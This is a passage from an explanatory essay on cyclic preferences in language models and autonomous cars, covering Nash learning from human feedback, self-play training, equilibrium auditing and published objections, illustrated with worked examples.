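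Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether random error around a single ranking could explain such results. They had seven open-weight models compare 50 items in each of four domains. In one domain, the models chose which of two people to sacrifice in a dilemma about a runaway car. GPT-OSS 20B picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and domain, the inconsistencies were larger than error around one ranking could produce, even when the wording and order of presentation stayed fixed. A statistical model that randomly draws one of up to five coherent rankings for each answer usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single ranking with random error.

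This doesn't mean that the models hold several sets of values, because the same pattern appeared when they compared the populations of American cities, where a cycle is plainly a mistake. Two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B place Denver third of 50 cities, while its most common ranking places Denver 41st. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like several rankings.

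### A policy that no other beats more than half the time

If every outcome loses to another, a designer can still ask for a *policy* that doesn't lose. Munos and colleagues let two policies compete. Each produces an outcome, and a randomly chosen person picks the better one. The aim is to find the policy π whose win rate against its strongest opponent π′ is as high as possible:

> max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

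No policy can achieve a value above one half, because an opponent can copy it and tie. On a finite set of outcomes, John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem guarantees that some policy achieves one half if policies may randomize. Such a policy is one side of a Nash equilibrium, so Munos and colleagues call the method *Nash learning from human feedback*.

For Ana, Ben and Chloe, let the car stop with probability *p*, squeeze past with probability *q* and cross with probability *r*. Identical outcomes count as half a win. Against an opponent that always stops, the car's win rate is

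> ½*p* + ⅓*q* + ⅔*r*.

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is at least one half exactly when *r* ≥ *q*. Likewise, the car needs *p* ≥ *r* to reach at least one half against an opponent that always squeezes past, and *q* ≥ *p* against one that always crosses. Together, these conditions force all three probabilities to be equal, so the car must choose each option a third of the time. It then also reaches at least one half against opponents that randomize, because the result against them is an average of the results against these three.

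The solution changes if the groups differ in size. Suppose 40% of people rank the options like Ana, 30% like Ben and 30% like Chloe. Then 70% prefer stopping to squeezing past, 70% prefer squeezing past to crossing, and 60% prefer crossing to stopping. In a three-way cycle, each option's probability is proportional to how far the majority between the other two options exceeds 50%. The margins here are 20, 20 and 10 points, so the car crosses 40% of the time, stops 40% and squeezes past 20%. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks stopping highest, so a policy that maximizes the model's reward would always stop, although 60% of people prefer crossing to stopping.

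### Training such a policy

The calculation can be done by hand for three options, but a language model can produce far too many responses to list. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses self-play, in which the program draws several trajectories from the current policy, compares them with one another, and rewards each by the share of the others it beats. If the policy stops too often, crossing wins most of its comparisons and becomes more frequent, which then makes squeezing past more successful. On simulated control tasks, this method learned more efficiently than methods with a reward model.

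In many algorithms of this kind, only the average of all past policies approaches the equilibrium, while the latest policy may keep cycling. Munos and colleagues train against a blend of the current policy and the original one, which avoids the need to store old policies. They prove that the latest policy then converges in a simplified setting, and test a practical version on text summarization.

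Their proof relies on a penalty for moving away from the original policy. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) also explains, the penalty makes the equilibrium unique. But it weakens the guarantee, because another policy may now win more than half the time if it is further from the original one. A developer who claims a trained policy is unbeaten should therefore state the size of the penalty.

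*Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to several criteria, each of which may contain cycles. A language model compared responses to 100 prompts, either on a whole checklist at once or on one item at a time. Judging items separately reduced cycles but didn't eliminate them. The researchers then trained a policy to do well on whichever criterion is worst for it, against opponents close to the original policy. A judge preferred its responses to the original model's about three-quarters of the time.

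With several criteria, there may be no policy that wins at least half the time on all of them. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each represent a criterion, any policy that doesn't always stop loses on Ana's criterion to one that does, and any policy that doesn't always squeeze past loses on Ben's to one that does. The worst-case method still finds the best available compromise, but another policy may beat it on some criterion.

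### The equilibrium as a specification

Nash learning restores a requirement that a system can meet, namely that no other policy beats it more than half the time. An auditor can test this by looking for a policy that does. If one exists, some policy that always gives the same outcome also beats the system, so the auditor can search single outcomes instead of policies. As with trajectories, a failed test produces a specific counterexample, and a pass is only as reliable as the search. Close contests require many comparisons, roughly 2,500 to tell a 52% win rate from a tie.

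The auditor can't judge a single run this way, because whatever the car does in front of the parked vehicle, two of Ana, Ben and Chloe would have preferred something else. The requirement applies to how often the car does each thing, so the auditor needs many runs or access to the policy's probabilities. The car must also make its random choice once and stick to it, since choosing again at every replanning step would make it weave.

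Whether randomizing is acceptable depends on the task. Munos and colleagues argue that it reflects the diversity of human preferences better than always giving one answer, and this seems right for a question of taste that many people ask. Randomizing is much harder to defend when some options are more dangerous than others. For the three trajectories in the tolerance example, the equilibrium also gives each a probability of one third, so the car would vary its clearance at random because of a badly written rule, which the designer should fix.

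The equilibrium can also change in odd ways when the options change. If the car can only stop or squeeze past, the equilibrium is to always stop, because a majority prefers it. Once the car can also cross the line, it sometimes squeezes past. But the old policy is still an equilibrium if it wins at least half the time against the new option, so an auditor can test the new option without recomputing the equilibrium.

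Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, also object that the equilibrium doesn't choose options in proportion to their support. With two options and a majority of 50.1%, it always chooses the majority's favorite, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses that choice completely. In the population with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, squeezing past and crossing are each the favorite of 30% of people, but the car crosses twice as often as it squeezes past.

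Kim and colleagues also note that an option can become less likely after people move it *up* in their rankings. Suppose that 10% of people, who now rank the options like Ana, used to put squeezing past first, stopping second and crossing last. At that time, 60% of people preferred stopping to squeezing past, and the car stopped 50% of the time. After the 10% moved stopping to first place, that majority rose to 70%, but the car stopped only 40% of the time. The larger margin between stopping and squeezing past makes crossing more likely and the other two options less likely, which a regulator would have trouble explaining to the public.

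### Noise, missing context and imposed coherence

Some researchers treat cycles as errors to remove. *ELSPR* (2025) describes a method for removing intransitive preferences from the data used to train model judges. Good evidence supports this view when the judge is weak or the options are close. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions, its comparisons of 20 language models contained no cycles. But removing every cycle from data that come from many people can remove a real disagreement. More comparisons help to distinguish errors from real disagreement, because random errors average out, while the 2–1 majorities among Ana, Ben and Chloe stay the same however often they vote.

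Cycles can also come from missing context, and adding that context is then a better remedy. The professor's choices make sense once the student knows where she teaches each day. If drivers prefer stopping in school zones and crossing the line on empty roads, the ranking should take location into account. But adding context can't resolve a conflict of values. Chawla and colleagues found three patterns in human answers to the dilemmas about the runaway car. The most common, which accounted for 59% of comparisons, tended to protect children and pregnant women, while another, which accounted for 26%, favored doctors and executives. A personal assistant could learn its own user's ranking, but a car on a public road affects people with all of these views.

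A designer can also rule out cycles by putting the priorities in a fixed order, as a rulebook does. This is the safest choice for a car, because its behavior stays predictable and anyone can see which priority decided a case. But whatever order the designer chooses for lane keeping, clearance and progress, the resulting ranking of stopping, squeezing past and crossing contradicts a majority on at least one pair. One reasonable approach is to overrule the smallest majority. In the population with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%, that means overruling the 60% who prefer crossing to stopping, which gives Ana's ranking. When the three groups are equal, all the majorities are the same size, so the designer has no reason based on the votes to overrule one rather than another.
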